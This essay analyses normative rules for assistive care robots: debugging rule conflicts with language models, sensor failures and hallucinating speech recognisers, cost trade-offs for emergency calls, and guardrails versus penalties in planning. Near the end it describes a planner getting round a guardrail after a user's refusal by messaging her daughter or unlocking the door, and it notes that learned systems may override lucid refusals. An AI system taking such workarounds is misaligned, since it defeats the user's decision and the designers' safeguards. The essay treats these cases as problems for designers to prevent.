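A checker's output can be hard to read. For two contradictory rules about minor falls, SLEECVAL returns little more than the fall, the emergency level and a row of tocks. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, pass this output to a language model, together with the rules and a description of the system. The model explains the situation in plain English and suggests two fixes. The checker still decides whether the rules conflict, so an error by the model cannot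 hide a conflict the checker has found.

Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tried the tool on sets of four rules with planted errors, with 25 minutes for each set. Without the language model, both groups fixed half the errors in that time. With it, both fixed all of them, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in 25. The average time per fix was 4.7 minutes with the model and 12.5 without it, a reduction of about 63%. Both groups used the model in their first task but not their second, so tiredness could explain part of the difference, although practice should have helped them in the second task. Some of the suggested fixes contained syntax errors.

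The study measured how quickly the groups removed conflicts, but they could always remove one easily by weakening a norm. Deleting the refusal clause from R3 would resolve its clash with R2 at once. People proposed cutting the ban to one minute, which came close to doing that. A tool that offers two fixes in seconds makes it more tempting to accept whichever one passes the check. Somebody should reread each repaired rule to see whether it still serves the purpose of the original principle.

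Language models may be more useful for the problem of unrelated names. Kleijwegt and colleagues mention earlier work that uses a model to identify how a system's capabilities relate in meaning. A model could identify moving away as a kind of movement, and a person could then confirm this and add it to the rules.

### Turing's objection

Checkers can make a rule set consistent but not complete. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that no set of rules can describe what a person should do "in every conceivable set of circumstances". His example was a faulty traffic light that shows red and green together. One might decide that stopping is safest, but that could cause further difficulty later. The fault is itself a disruption, which suggests that rulebooks will tend to fail when sensors and surroundings do.

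One reply is that SLEEC rules are meant only to constrain a robot's responses in certain situations, and its planner handles the rest. The robot then won't freeze when no rule applies, but it could still do harm, because the planner may do whatever it rates highest. The call two minutes after a refusal is an example.

Another reply is that people can add exceptions as they discover the need for them, much as courts refine the law. The public repository helps, since a team building a new care robot can start from exceptions that others have found. But exceptions have their own exceptions, as the curtain rule shows, and extending the factory robot's rules made them contradictory. People also add an exception only after someone has faced the situation it covers, and that person may have been lying on the floor in need of help.

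A better reply to Turing's objection is that a rule can cover circumstances that nobody has imagined. "Never send video from the bathroom without the user's consent" applies in a fire, during a power cut and when a new type of camera arrives. A team can go further with a satisfiability checker, which considers all possible sequences of the events in its model. If the checker finds that a listed harm is impossible under the rules, nobody needs to enumerate the circumstances in which it might have occurred. However, the team cannot guarantee that the rule will be right in all circumstances. The ban on video would also stop the robot from showing paramedics an unconscious woman in the bathroom. Turing's objection holds against rules that are both complete and always right, but a team can have complete coverage for a few harms if it accepts that the rule will sometimes give a bad result.

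Stakeholders must still decide which harms to list and when to stop. Calinescu and colleagues consider this an open problem and call for formal criteria for when stakeholders may stop adding to the rules. Until such criteria exist, a team could count the new concerns from each round of review and stop when several rounds in a row, with different people, produce none.

### Written and learned norms

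A designer could also leave the rules out and train the robot on examples of good and bad behaviour, or on people's ratings of its choices. The best argument for this is that norms cover more than any list of named events can. Suppose the user says after her fall, "Don't ring anyone yet, but if I'm not up by the time the kettle boils, ring my daughter." R3′ has two measures to represent this, and neither captures the condition or the daughter. A system that has learned from many conversations could do what she asked. It could also notice when she says "I'm fine" in a voice nothing like her usual one. It also has some chance of acting sensibly in a situation that nobody listed, which is where Turing's objection applies to a rulebook.

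The best argument for written rules is that people can see what they have agreed to. A lawyer, a nurse and the user's daughter can all read R3′, notice that it protects a refusal for only one minute, and object. A trained system has no such text to read. It may have learned to respect refusals in general but override them when the speaker sounds old or confused, and a few demonstrations would not reveal that. If its training rewarded successful rescues, it may well have learned to call for help too readily, because an unwanted call rarely looks like a failure in the data.

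Testing can reveal such habits but needs many trials. If a system makes no errors in $n$ independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about $3/n$. To show that it overrides fewer than one lucid refusal in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 refusals without an error, and these would have to resemble the refusals it meets in people's homes. A new microphone or a new group of users may invalidate the result. By comparison, LEGOS-SLEEC examined the home robot's 39 rules in 30 seconds. Written rules are also easier to change, since a company can update a guardrail to match new consent arrangements without retraining the whole robot.

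This comparison favours written rules too much, because the checker tests the rules and not the robot. The measure humanAssents comes from a speech recogniser, a learned system that needs as much testing as any other. Once the norm is written down, testers need to establish only whether the recogniser detects refusals, instead of whether the robot respects them. That is easier to test, but the answer is still statistical.

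Calinescu and colleagues combine the two approaches. They use the rules to label training data, so that the robot learns from falls with and without assent, and also as guardrails that can block its actions. The combination is sensible, and it works best when written rules cover norms that have clear triggers and whose violation nobody can undo, such as the limits on calls and video. Learned behaviour is better for tone of voice, the timing of a reminder and other matters where a small mistake does little harm and a list of rules would never end. Where a rule and learned judgement disagree, the guardrail prevails, so the robot will sometimes follow a rule when its learned choice would have been better. A user who asked it to wait for the kettle could fairly complain about that, and her complaint would be a good reason to revise the rule.

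## Rules whose conditions cannot be read reliably

A guardrail can overrule the rest of a robot's software, but a disruption can corrupt the measures the guardrail relies on. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* tested a program that applies nine SLEEC rules to a care robot, and the program chose the expected response in all 750 test cases. The researchers fed the conditions directly into the software instead of using the robot's own perception, so the test does not show what the program does when the camera or microphone supplies a wrong reading or none.

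### The fall rule with a failed microphone

The repaired fall rule, R3′, requires a call within four minutes of a fall, but bars the call for one minute if the user responds and does not assent. After a microphone failure, the rule's effect depends on how the robot decides that the user has responded. After asking whether she is okay, the robot could listen for a voice, watch for movement, or both. The last column of the table covers a different fault, in which the microphone outputs a hum that the speech recogniser turns into stray words.

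| User | Working microphone | Silent microphone, robot only listens | Silent microphone, robot also watches for movement | Humming microphone, stray words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes | Must call within 4 minutes | Must call within 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute, then no duty to call | No call for 1 minute, then no duty to call |
| Says no | No call for 1 minute, then no duty to call | Must call within 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute, then no duty to call | No call for 1 minute, then no duty to call |
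| Unconscious | Must call within 4 minutes | Must call within 4 minutes | Must call within 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute, then no duty to call |

A robot that judges consciousness only by listening treats all three women as unconscious, so it calls even for the one who said no. If it also watches for movement, it avoids that mistake, but it now sees that the woman shouting "yes" is awake. Since it hears no assent from her, R3′ bars the call she is asking for. Picking up stray words is the worst fault, because it bars the call for the unconscious woman, whom the rule was revised to protect.

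Speech recognisers sometimes produce words that nobody said. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's widely used recogniser Whisper on 301,317 recordings that contained no speech. It produced text for 40.3% of them. A quarter of these outputs were "thank you", and just under 1% were "okay". If a home robot used Whisper to listen for an answer to its question, an unconscious woman could appear to have replied "thank you". The risk of invented text may also be higher for an injured person who can still speak. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites earlier work that found more of it in recordings with long pauses or a weak voice.

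Making a speech recogniser less likely to invent words can also make it miss real speech. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested several versions of Whisper on 42 clips of faint background noise from a quiet room. The standard large model wrote words for 61.9% of them. A version that other developers had trained partly on non-speech audio did so for only 16.7%, but it recovered 41.1% of short phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, against 69.8% for the standard model. It also returned nothing for 58% of clips in which a sound or word was repeated, so it might miss a user saying "no, no, no". Zolkepli then trained the model on both non-speech audio and synthetic recordings of the phrases it tends to invent. This reduced the rate on the quiet-room clips to 2.4%, or one clip, and raised recovery to 82.7%, but the new model still wrote words for almost half of a set of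 difficult real recordings that contained no voice.

### A fixed default

The simplest way to handle a missing reading is to set a fixed default, such as "if there is no answer, assume that she does not assent". Programmers often set one without noticing. Troquard and colleagues translate SLEEC rules into a logic in which every sensed fact is true or false, and propose running them in languages such as Prolog. These languages use "negation as failure", which treats any statement the program cannot prove as false, so a reading that never arrives counts as false.

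The effect of a missing reading then depends on how an engineer phrased the measure. Troquard and colleagues use the variable "the user is dressed" in their curtain rule. If the camera fails, the program cannot prove that she is dressed, so it keeps the curtains closed unless she is severely distressed. If they had used "the user is undressed", the same failure would open the curtains. R3′ has the same weakness. If it used humanRefuses instead of humanAssents, a silent microphone would never bar a call.

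A fixed default is easy to read and for a checker to analyse, and it is good enough for some measures. But it does not distinguish "she said no" from "the robot heard nothing", and no single default suits all three women in the table.

### A third value with its own response

A team can keep that difference by letting a measure take the value "unknown" and writing a response for it. In a rule language with only yes-or-no measures, a second measure such as assentKnown can record whether assent is known. After a fall, the rule could then require the robot to ask again in another way if assent is unknown, perhaps by showing a light and asking the user to raise an arm.

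*From Companion to Guardian* (Meng, Sandoval and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system on a four-legged robot for older people who live alone. When its camera software detects a sudden drop, prolonged lying or prolonged eye closure, the robot stops, turns a light yellow and asks "Are you okay?" The user can answer aloud or press a button. If she does neither, the robot raises an alarm after 60 seconds, or after 40 or 20 seconds if it detects further signs. All 105 software tests and 25 staged trials followed the intended steps, but one researcher acted out every staged trial in a laboratory, and the team did not measure false alarms.

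The prototype still treats an unconscious woman and one who says "okay" into a dead microphone and cannot reach the button as the same case, "no answer", and raises the same alarm for both. The robot could tell them apart by playing a tone through its speaker and checking whether the microphone picks it up. If the test fails, it can say that it cannot hear her, so that she knows to wave.

Allowing "unknown" as a third value raises the number of combinations from 4 to 9 for two yes-or-no measures, and from 1,024 to 59,049 for ten. Software can search that many, but people have to agree on the responses, so it would be sensible to start with the measures that control irreversible actions. The rules also need a response for when a measure stays unknown, because if the user never waves, the robot must still either call or not call.

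### A degree of truth

Assadi and Inverardi let a measure take any value between 0 and 1. In their version of the curtain rule, the user rates how much each kind of garment counts toward being dressed. A dress might score 1, trousers 0.5, a T-shirt 0.4, a sock 0.12 and a hat 0.11. The robot adds up the scores of what she is wearing and compares the total with her own threshold, say 0.8. She counts as dressed in a T-shirt and trousers, which total 0.9, but not in one sock and a hat, which total 0.23.

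Distress takes more steps. The software reads her age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature, and gives each a degree of membership in overlapping groups. A blood pressure might be 0.7 "high" and 0.3 "medium". A table of rules assigns a distress level $D_i$ to every combination of groups: 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high. Each rule gets a weight $w_i$ equal to the smallest of its four memberships, and the final score is the weighted average

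$$D^* = \frac{\sum_i w_i D_i}{\sum_i w_i} .$$

Suppose the other three readings each fall entirely into one group, and the table lists "high distress" for high blood pressure and "medium distress" for medium blood pressure. The score is then $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.71$. If she is undressed, the robot opens the curtains only when the score exceeds 0.6, so it would open them here. Assadi and Inverardi's only evaluation is one worked case with a score of 0.635, and they don't show the arithmetic. They report no trial with a robot or patients.

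The method suits concepts that come in degrees, and it is a good way to let a user define "dressed" for herself. It doesn't help much with a failed sensor, because the score represents how distressed someone is, not how uncertain the robot is about it. If the blood pressure cuff fails, the formula has no memberships to use. Setting them to 0 makes every weight 0 and the score 0 divided by 0. Setting all three to 1, because any value is possible, gives a score of 0.5 if the table assigns low, medium and high distress to low, medium and high pressure. A woman known to be moderately distressed gets the same score. Similarly, an assent value of 0.5 could mean a reluctant yes or a clear yes through a bad microphone, and the robot should respond to those differently.

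### A probability weighed against costs

The remaining treatment estimates how likely it is that a call is needed and compares the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability of need, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of missing a needed call and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of an unwanted one. Calling has the lower expected cost when

$$p \, C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\, C_{\text{false}}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{1}{1+k}, \qquad k = \frac{C_{\text{miss}}}{C_{\text{false}}} .$$

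If failing to make a needed call is 50 times worse than making an unwanted one, the robot should call once the chance that a call is needed exceeds 1/51, or about 2%.

As an illustration, suppose that the user wants a call or is unconscious after 40 out of 100 falls, and refuses a call after the other 60. Suppose also that the recogniser reports "no" for 95% of the users who refuse and, wrongly, for 5% of the others.

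| What the robot has to go on | Falls that need a call | Falls that do not | Chance of need | If a miss is 50 times worse | If a miss is 20 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead microphone | 40 | 60 | 40% | Call | Call |
| One "no" | 2 | 57 | 3.4% | Call | Do not call |
| Two "no"s | 0.1 | 54.15 | 0.2% | Do not call | Do not call |

With a dead microphone, the calculation gives the same answer as calling by default. The second row is more troubling. At a ratio of 50, a robot whose recogniser is right 95% of the time calls an ambulance for a woman who has plainly refused one, because it might have misheard her. Asking twice solves this if the errors are independent, but they often won't be, since the accent or kitchen fan that garbled her first answer will probably garble the second. A nod or a button press is better evidence than another spoken "no".

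The probabilities are also hard to estimate. Meng and colleagues add up hand-set weights, 0.55 for a fall, 0.35 for lying and 0.25 for closed eyes, and warn that the total is not a calibrated probability of an emergency. A person asleep on her sofa scores 0.60, and a robot that treated this as a 60% chance of need would call for help every time she napped. To show that fewer than 2% of people who clearly refuse help really need it, a team would have to observe about 150 clear refusals and find no such case.

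For these reasons the calculation is probably more useful while people are writing the rules than while the robot is running. The team can use rough probabilities to choose the response to "unknown" and to decide how many refusals the robot must hear. The user and her family can then read the resulting rule, which they could not do with a probability that changes every second.

### Who sets the 50

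Every way of handling a doubtful reading implies a ratio between how bad the two possible errors are, even if nobody wrote it down. A robot that calls for help when there is a 1% chance that it is needed behaves as if a missed call were at least 99 times worse than an unwanted one. Whoever picks the default, usually an engineer, therefore also picks the ratio.

The company that runs the service has a reason to set the ratio high, because a user's death would probably cost it far more than a hundred annoyed users would. The user's daughter may want it higher still, but the user may want it much lower, since she has to let the ambulance crew in. A high ratio also burdens the people who answer emergency calls.

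One can ask the user how many unnecessary visits she would accept to avoid one occasion when she needs help and nobody comes. If she says five, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%, and the robot will take one clear "no" as final. If she says 50, it will ask again. Her answer should probably carry the most weight, within limits the emergency service can accept.

The ratio also counts both a call for a sleeping user and a call against a user's express refusal as "unwanted", although only the second overrides a decision she has made. Someone who thinks that a lucid refusal settles the matter will leave it out of the calculation and use probabilities only to decide whether she did refuse. That position is consistent with the earlier conclusion about the lucid user, and it requires a recogniser good enough to make misheard refusals rare.

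### Readings that have gone out of date

A reading that was accurate when the robot took it can be wrong by the time a rule uses it. Calinescu and colleagues point out that user consent needs renewal only over days or weeks, while a robot's sensing and decisions run in fractions of a second. The enforcement program in *Runtime Enforcement* took 76 milliseconds on average to respond to a changed condition. It re-runs its rules when a condition changes, so a sensor frozen at its last value would probably not trigger them.

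Designers therefore have to convert between the two time scales. The robot that Meng and colleagues built counts a person as lying down only after five continuous seconds, and ignores gaps of up to one second, so a single bad camera frame does not start a safety check. Evidence of a fall expires after 30 seconds and a distressed phrase after 10, but the countdown to the alarm continues after they expire, which is sensible because the fall may still be dangerous when the robot no longer sees it.

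The user's "okay", by contrast, cancels the check, and the robot then ignores her lying position until she gets up. Suppose she says "okay" from the floor and loses consciousness ten minutes later with her face turned away from the camera. The robot has no new fall to detect and cannot see her eyes, so it does not ask again. Her "okay" has no expiry time, though it can go out of date within minutes.

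How long a robot should rely on a user's consent depends on how likely she is to have changed her mind, and on how much worse it is to act without consent than to ask again needlessly. Suppose the user agreed to let a remote operator see video when the microphone fails, and assume for illustration a 1% chance each day that she changes her mind without telling the robot. After $t$ days, the chance that her consent has lapsed is $1 - 0.99^t$. If streaming without consent is 20 times worse than asking her again needlessly, the robot should ask once that chance exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%, which happens on the fifth day.

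A time limit on her answers is not enough, though. Consent she gave while dressed in her living room does not obviously cover the bathroom, even an hour later, and if she refused before hitting her head, she should be asked again afterwards. A better measure would record when and in what situation she answered, and revert to "unknown" when either no longer fits. An old "yes" to video can expire and become "ask her", but an old "no" should not become permission.

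### Should doubt always favour safety?

A designer might avoid most of this work by choosing the safer action whenever a reading is doubtful. This is attractive because an unneeded call wastes an hour, while a missed one may lead to a death. Meng and colleagues cite two findings that support it. People who lie on the floor for a long time after a fall face a higher risk of complications and death, and many older people who own an alarm pendant do not press it in an emergency because they don't want to burden anyone.

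The bathroom is a hard case for the policy of sending video to an operator whenever the robot is in doubt. Running water masks a voice, steam blurs a camera and a closed door blocks both, so the robot will routinely be unsure there. If the user goes in eight times a day and 5% of her visits leave the robot unsure, the policy would show her to a stranger about 146 times a year. Nobody can undo those viewings, so the claim that only missed emergencies are irreversible is false here. People also reject cameras at home over privacy, and if she unplugs the robot, it cannot call for help. The robot could take milder steps, such as knocking, asking more loudly or asking her daughter to ring. It could also analyse the images itself without storing or sending them, as the prototype by Meng and colleagues does, although some users will object to any camera in a bathroom.

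Repeated false calls are a problem even for someone who cares only about safety. Dozing on a sofa can start the prototype's 60-second check, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a sleeping user may not hear the question. If a user naps every day and sleeps through the question one time in ten, the prototype will raise about three false alarms a month. It can send these to chosen contacts by text or email. But if a company connected 10,000 such robots directly to an ambulance service, they would make about 1,000 false calls a day. At an hour each, the calls would occupy more than 40 crews around the clock while other patients waited.

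False calls also make later calls less effective. After twenty visits to a woman who was asleep, a dispatcher may well give her address a lower priority, and the next time she may be on the floor. The ratio of 50 assumes that each unwanted call does as much harm as the last, which is roughly true of only the first few. Meng and colleagues suggest that the robot could consider the time of day and whether she is on a bed or sofa, and ask a second time before raising the alarm. If she is napping on the sofa at three in the afternoon, that would probably prevent most false alarms but add another minute's delay. That minute matters much more if the robot has just seen her fall, so the rule for that case should keep the shorter wait.

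## Changing the plan without breaking a norm

Asking again or waiting helps with a doubtful reading, but a robot whose camera has permanently failed needs another way to bring the user her lunchtime tablets. Each alternative affects her differently. Choosing between them is a form of self-adaptation, in which a running system changes its own plan, settings or components in response to what it observes.

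### The adaptation loop

Engineers often build self-adaptation as a loop called MAPE-K, in which four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) share a store of knowledge. When the camera fails, the monitoring step detects that the picture has been black for ten seconds although the room lights are on. The analysis step identifies two of the robot's goals that this threatens, carrying things and noticing falls. The planning step looks for another way to achieve each goal, and the execution step carries out the change. The loop then repeats, because the new plan may fail too.

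The shared knowledge includes a model of the system that records which sensors work, where the furniture stands and how often each plan succeeds. The robot has to keep this model up to date, or it would keep choosing plans that had stopped working. For example, if it has delivered tablets without a camera in eight of ten trials, it estimates an 80% chance of success. If the next delivery fails, it should lower that estimate to 8 in 11, or 73%.

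Changing the plan also takes time. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* uses the term "quiescent" for a state that is stable enough for a system to change its behaviour safely. A robot carrying a pan of boiling water has to put it down before it does anything else. Calinescu and colleagues show how such a delay can break a norm. They consider a design in which the home robot finishes its current task before it turns to an emergency. In a sample run, the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. Three minutes pass before it abandons the errand and two more before it calls for help, although the fall rule allows four minutes in all. The designers therefore have to fit four delays inside the deadline:

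$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{make safe}} + t_{\text{ask}} + t_{\text{call}} \le 4 \text{ minutes}.$$

A check that measured only how quickly the robot calls once it has started to respond would miss the problem.

### Finding a new plan

The simplest way to plan a response to a disruption is to look up a ready-made one. For disruptions to a social exchange, such as a spill or a client changing an order, *Towards socially-competent and culturally-adaptive artificial agents* (2023) compares this with a more flexible design. In the simpler design, one module recognises the disruption and another matches it to a remark that suits the culture, such as an apology for a spill or a remark that plays down a changed order. The more flexible design passes the disruption to a planner, which looks for a repair that causes no further disruption.

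People can review every response in a list before the robot uses any of them, which is a strong reason to use a list for common faults. But a list covers only the disruptions that somebody thought of, and its responses may clash when two disruptions happen together. For example, if the robot watches for gestures when its microphone fails and listens when its camera fails, it has no usable response when both fail. A planner can handle combinations, but it may produce a plan that nobody has reviewed.

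To compare plans, a planner has to predict their outcomes. One method is probabilistic model checking, in which engineers describe the system as a set of states with probabilities or rates of moving between them, and software calculates the probability of a given outcome. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) applies it to a robot arm that helps a person with restricted mobility put on a coat. For example, it calculates the probability that the arm picks the coat off its peg within 90 seconds.

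An invented version shows how the calculation works. Each attempt takes 30 seconds on average and succeeds with probability $q$, and the arm tries again after a failure. If the length of an attempt follows an exponential distribution, the probability of success within $t$ seconds is

$$1 - e^{-qt/30} .$$

With $q = 0.8$, the arm has the coat within 90 seconds 91% of the time. If low sun dazzles its camera and halves $q$, the figure falls to 70%. A robot that keeps $q$ up to date can notice the drop and warn the person that dressing will take longer.

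The dressing robot also has to monitor the person, using either a fast classifier of medium accuracy or a slower, more accurate one that needs more computing power. The choice affects her safety, because a slow reading may arrive too late to stop the arm, and a wrong one may let it continue while it is hurting her.

For the home robot, the ALMI researchers applied the same method to the user's movements. *Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks* (Hamilton, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2022) represents the home as a graph, with places as points and the routes between them as links. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path by repeatedly extending the shortest unfinished route. A second module uses model checking to estimate where the person will go, so that the robot can change its path on the way. The paper illustrates the framework in simulation. *Adaptive planning for assistive-care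 robotic missions* (2026) presents a planning framework for robots that move among people at home. The University of York's *safe assistive care robots* explains that people move unpredictably and furniture gets rearranged, so the robot must keep assessing risk and adjusting its plan.

A prediction about the user changes the robot's route by changing the expected time to cross a link. Suppose the robot can cross a corridor in 20 seconds or take a 35-second detour through the living room. If there is a 30% chance of meeting the user in the corridor, and the robot would then wait 60 seconds, the corridor takes $20 + 0.3 \times 60 = 38$ seconds on average and the robot takes the detour. At a 20% chance, the corridor takes 32 seconds on average and the robot uses it.

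Adding seconds to the corridor's link accounts only for the time lost in a meeting, so the robot will still use the corridor whenever the detour is long enough. If the user walks with a frame and the robot must not crowd her in a narrow space, the planner should instead delete the corridor from the graph whenever the chance of meeting her exceeds some small value.

### Limits, guardrails and penalties

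A designer can build a norm into the loop in three places. A limit removes unacceptable plans before the planner compares the rest. A penalty lowers a plan's score based on how likely it is to breach the norm. A guardrail checks each action just before the robot carries it out.

The choice matters for the robot with the failed camera, which has three ways to bring the tablets. The norm is that no stranger sees the user without her agreement. The robot can navigate by laser scanner alone, which is slow and sometimes fails. It can let a remote operator steer using a fixed corridor camera, with software that blurs any person in the picture. Or it can send the operator the unblurred picture. The user is usually in another room, but she sometimes walks into view, and the blurring sometimes fails. In this invented example, the planner scores a plan by its success rate in percentage points, minus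 half a point for each minute it takes.

| Plan | Success | Minutes | Chance of breach | Score without the norm | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 5 | Score, penalty 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner only | 80% | 12 | 0% | 74 | **74** | **74** | **74** |
| Blurred video to an operator | 93% | 7 | 1% | 89.5 | **88.5** | **84.5** | **69.5** |
| Clear video to an operator | 98% | 4 | 6% | 96 | **90** | **66** | **−24** |

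The penalty is the number of points the planner subtracts for each percentage point of breach risk. Each percentage point of success is worth one point, so a penalty of 5 makes one breach count as much as five failed deliveries. Given the options' scores, the robot sends clear video if the penalty is below 1.3, blurred video if it is between 1.3 and 15.5, and no video if it is higher.

If the designer instead sets a limit on the chance of a breach, the planner does not use this exchange rate. Only the laser scanner meets a limit of 0.5%, but at 2% the planner chooses blurred video.

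At first, a limit of 0.5% and a penalty of 20 lead to the same choice. Then the robot fails to deliver one lot of tablets, and its estimate for the laser scanner drops from 80% to 73%. The plan's score falls to about 67, below the 69.5 for blurred video, so the robot with the penalty starts to send video to a stranger, even though the user cares about her privacy as much as she did the day before. The robot with the limit keeps using the laser scanner.

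The main argument against penalties for important norms is that the protection they give depends on how well the alternatives to breaking the norm work, and in a disruption those alternatives work badly. The user would lose her privacy when the robot was having trouble with its task.

Limits have their own weakness because they don't depend on what is at stake. Under a 0.5% limit, the robot rejects a plan with a 0.6% risk even if it is the only way to bring someone insulin, and treats a 0.4% risk as no worse than none. If no plan meets the limit, the robot has to stop or hand over to a person.

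A risk limit also needs to state the period it covers. If the replacement camera takes ten days to arrive and the robot delivers tablets three times a day, it makes 30 deliveries. At a 1% risk each, the chance of at least one breach is $1 - 0.99^{30}$, or 26%. To keep the total near 1%, the designer has to limit the risk of each delivery to about 0.03%. If she instead limits the average risk to 0.5%, the planner may use blurred video for a random half of the deliveries. This meets the limit and gives an average score of about 82, well above the 74 for the scanner alone, but about every second delivery carries a 1% risk, twice the average limit.

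The probabilities come from limited data, and a planner tends to pick plans whose risk has been underestimated. If the robot has 20 possible plans that each have a true breach risk of 3%, and engineers test each one 100 times, about four will show no more than one breach and pass a 1% limit by luck. The more plans the planner considers, the more of these it will find, so a designer who adds options should also demand more evidence for each.

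A guardrail acts on what is happening, so it does not depend on such predictions. The company could allow clear video but fit a guardrail that cuts the picture when a person appears. If the guardrail catches nine appearances out of ten, the risk of a breach falls from 6% to 0.6%. But the robot also loses its guide in 5.4% of deliveries, so its success rate falls from 98% to about 93%. A planner that does not account for the guardrail will still use the 98% figure.

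Checking one action at a time does not account for later steps. A guardrail may let the robot pick up a hot pan and then forbid it to enter the dining room because a guest there has asked for privacy. Each decision is correct, but together they leave the robot in the corridor with a hot pan. A constraint on whole plans would have prevented this, because the planner would have ruled out the only route before the robot picked up the pan.

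A planner may also find a way around a blocked action even if nobody intended it to. If a guardrail blocks the emergency call after the user has refused help, a planner that scores plans by how soon help arrives may message the user's daughter and ask her to call an ambulance. The guardrail allows this because it only checks calls. The designers can block the message too, but the planner may find another route, such as unlocking the door and sounding an alarm until a neighbour comes. It is more reliable to remove the goal, so that after a valid refusal a plan does not score higher for bringing an ambulance.

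A sensible design uses a limit for norms whose breach is irreversible, with a guardrail behind it in case the predictions are wrong. Penalties suit norms that come in degrees, such as speaking quietly or being punctual. Researchers on software agents have worked on related designs for years. *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance*, by van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, studies agents that reason about norms and adapt their behaviour to comply "if they choose to do so". That choice makes sense for a trader in an electronic market, but a user is unlikely to accept it from a robot in her bathroom. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms* (Olson and Salas-Damian, 2025) feeds norms that change over time into an AI system's planning, so its guardrails change with them.

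### Enforcing rules on a running robot

*Runtime Enforcement* contains the most detailed published test of a guardrail for SLEEC rules. In its scenario, a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre helps patients with diabetes follow a diet and an exercise programme. The enforcement software is a separate MAPE-K loop around the robot. A monitor turns sensor data into the conditions used in the rules, such as "the room is too warm" for 26°C or more. An enforcer runs the rules and returns the resulting duties, and an executor translates these into tasks. The robot's own software carries out the tasks, which override whatever it had planned. The enforcer can therefore add actions as well as block them.

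Under one of the nine rules, the robot changes its plan without breaking a privacy norm. Before a training session, the robot closes the door if the patient cares about privacy. If the room is too warm, it first asks whether the door may stay open. If the patient refuses, the robot closes the door, alerts a nurse and does not start the session. The researchers marked skipping the session as a loss for the patient's health that protects her privacy and prevents harm from the heat.

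They classify the robot's situation into three regions. It is "ethics-respectful" if no rule is triggered, "ethics-critical" if a rule is triggered and the robot can still do what the rule requires, and "ethics-disregarding" if the situation cannot be repaired. The robot can end up in the last region because a rule is missing or because it fails to do its duty, which can happen when a part breaks. For example, if the robot's speech fails, it can no longer ask about the door, and an ethics-critical situation becomes ethics-disregarding.

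The researchers worked out the expected responses for their 750 test cases from the same reading of the rules that the software uses. The software's perfect score therefore shows that it follows the rules faithfully, not that the rules are good. Under the mealtime rule, for example, the robot reminds a patient who is not ready to eat. If she is asleep, it wakes her gently. If she is in REM sleep, it leaves her asleep and informs a nurse, and if she is also at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), it alerts the nurse. The software nests these exceptions, as Troquard and colleagues do, so a patient who is awake and at risk gets only a reminder.

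Nesting also makes the rule fragile when a sensor fails. If the sleep-stage reading drops out and the software treats the missing value as "not in REM sleep", the exception for hypoglycaemia no longer applies, even though the glucose sensor still works. The robot then tries to wake the patient and alerts a nurse only if that has not worked after five minutes. The prototype on the humanoid robot does not yet implement time limits, so the deadline would have no effect there. A designer can avoid this dependence on the sleep-stage reading by putting the most urgent exception in its own rule.

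Four academics who had published on SLEEC rules reviewed the nine rules in interviews and suggested changes, including to the rule about the warm room. The study does not report a review by nurses or patients, who might have noticed the gap at mealtimes.

Rule checkers treat two contradictory duties as unrelated if their names differ. The researchers' modelling language addresses this weakness by letting a designer declare that two duties exclude each other, such as opening and closing the same door. Software then looks for situations in which the rules would require both, but someone still has to list the pairs.

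The software's delay averaged 76 milliseconds and was at most 104, which is negligible for a rule with a deadline in minutes. It would matter more in a car, which travels about 2.3 metres in 76 milliseconds at 110 km/h. The enforcer accounted for about 44 of the 76 milliseconds, although running the rules took less than 2 on average. The researchers also generated 110 artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses, and the time needed to run the rules rose roughly with the square of the number of clauses. With about 300 clauses, it was under 300 milliseconds. The largest published rule set they considered has 39 rules with about 1.5 clauses each, and artificial sets of that size took around 15 milliseconds.

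In these tests the enforcement software ran on a workstation that the robot reached over Wi-Fi. This is convenient for experiments but risky in use, because if the network failed, the robot's own planner would keep running without the enforcement software. A home robot should either run that software on board or limit itself to harmless actions when the connection drops.

The study leaves fault recovery and mission replanning to the robot's own software. The researchers intend to connect the duties with planning in later work. For now, when the planner proposes a new plan after a fault, the enforcer can override parts of it but cannot signal to the planner in advance which plans to avoid. The researchers tested only one of the nine rules on the humanoid robot itself.

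### Preparing for disruptions before deployment

A team can also look for the effects of disruptions while it is still writing the rules, which is the aim of the DOMINOS project. According to RAi UK's annual report, the project extended its tools for debugging norms to identify, analyse and mitigate disruptions, and is applying them to a robotic system for inclusive breast screening. Calinescu and colleagues write on the project's page that they developed the method from their repository of use cases and have taught their tools and processes in tutorials. These summaries by the funder and the team do not set out the steps of the method or report test results, and no published paper appears to do so.

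A team could assemble something similar from the published pieces. It would list the disruptions that could corrupt or disable each event, measure and response in the rules, then the possible workarounds for each disruption and their effects on people nearby. Each harmful side effect would become a concern that a rule checker can test for, such as "a stranger sees the user while the microphone is out". If no workaround passes, the team would know before deployment that it needs another sensor.

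Much of this work is tedious, and the number of cases grows quickly. A rule set with 25 measures and three kinds of disruption for each has 75 single cases, which a few people could review in a day or two. Pairs of disruptions add another 2,700. The team would have to leave most pairs to software and review only those that a single cause could produce, such as a power cut that disables the lights, the Wi-Fi and the smoke alarm's connection.

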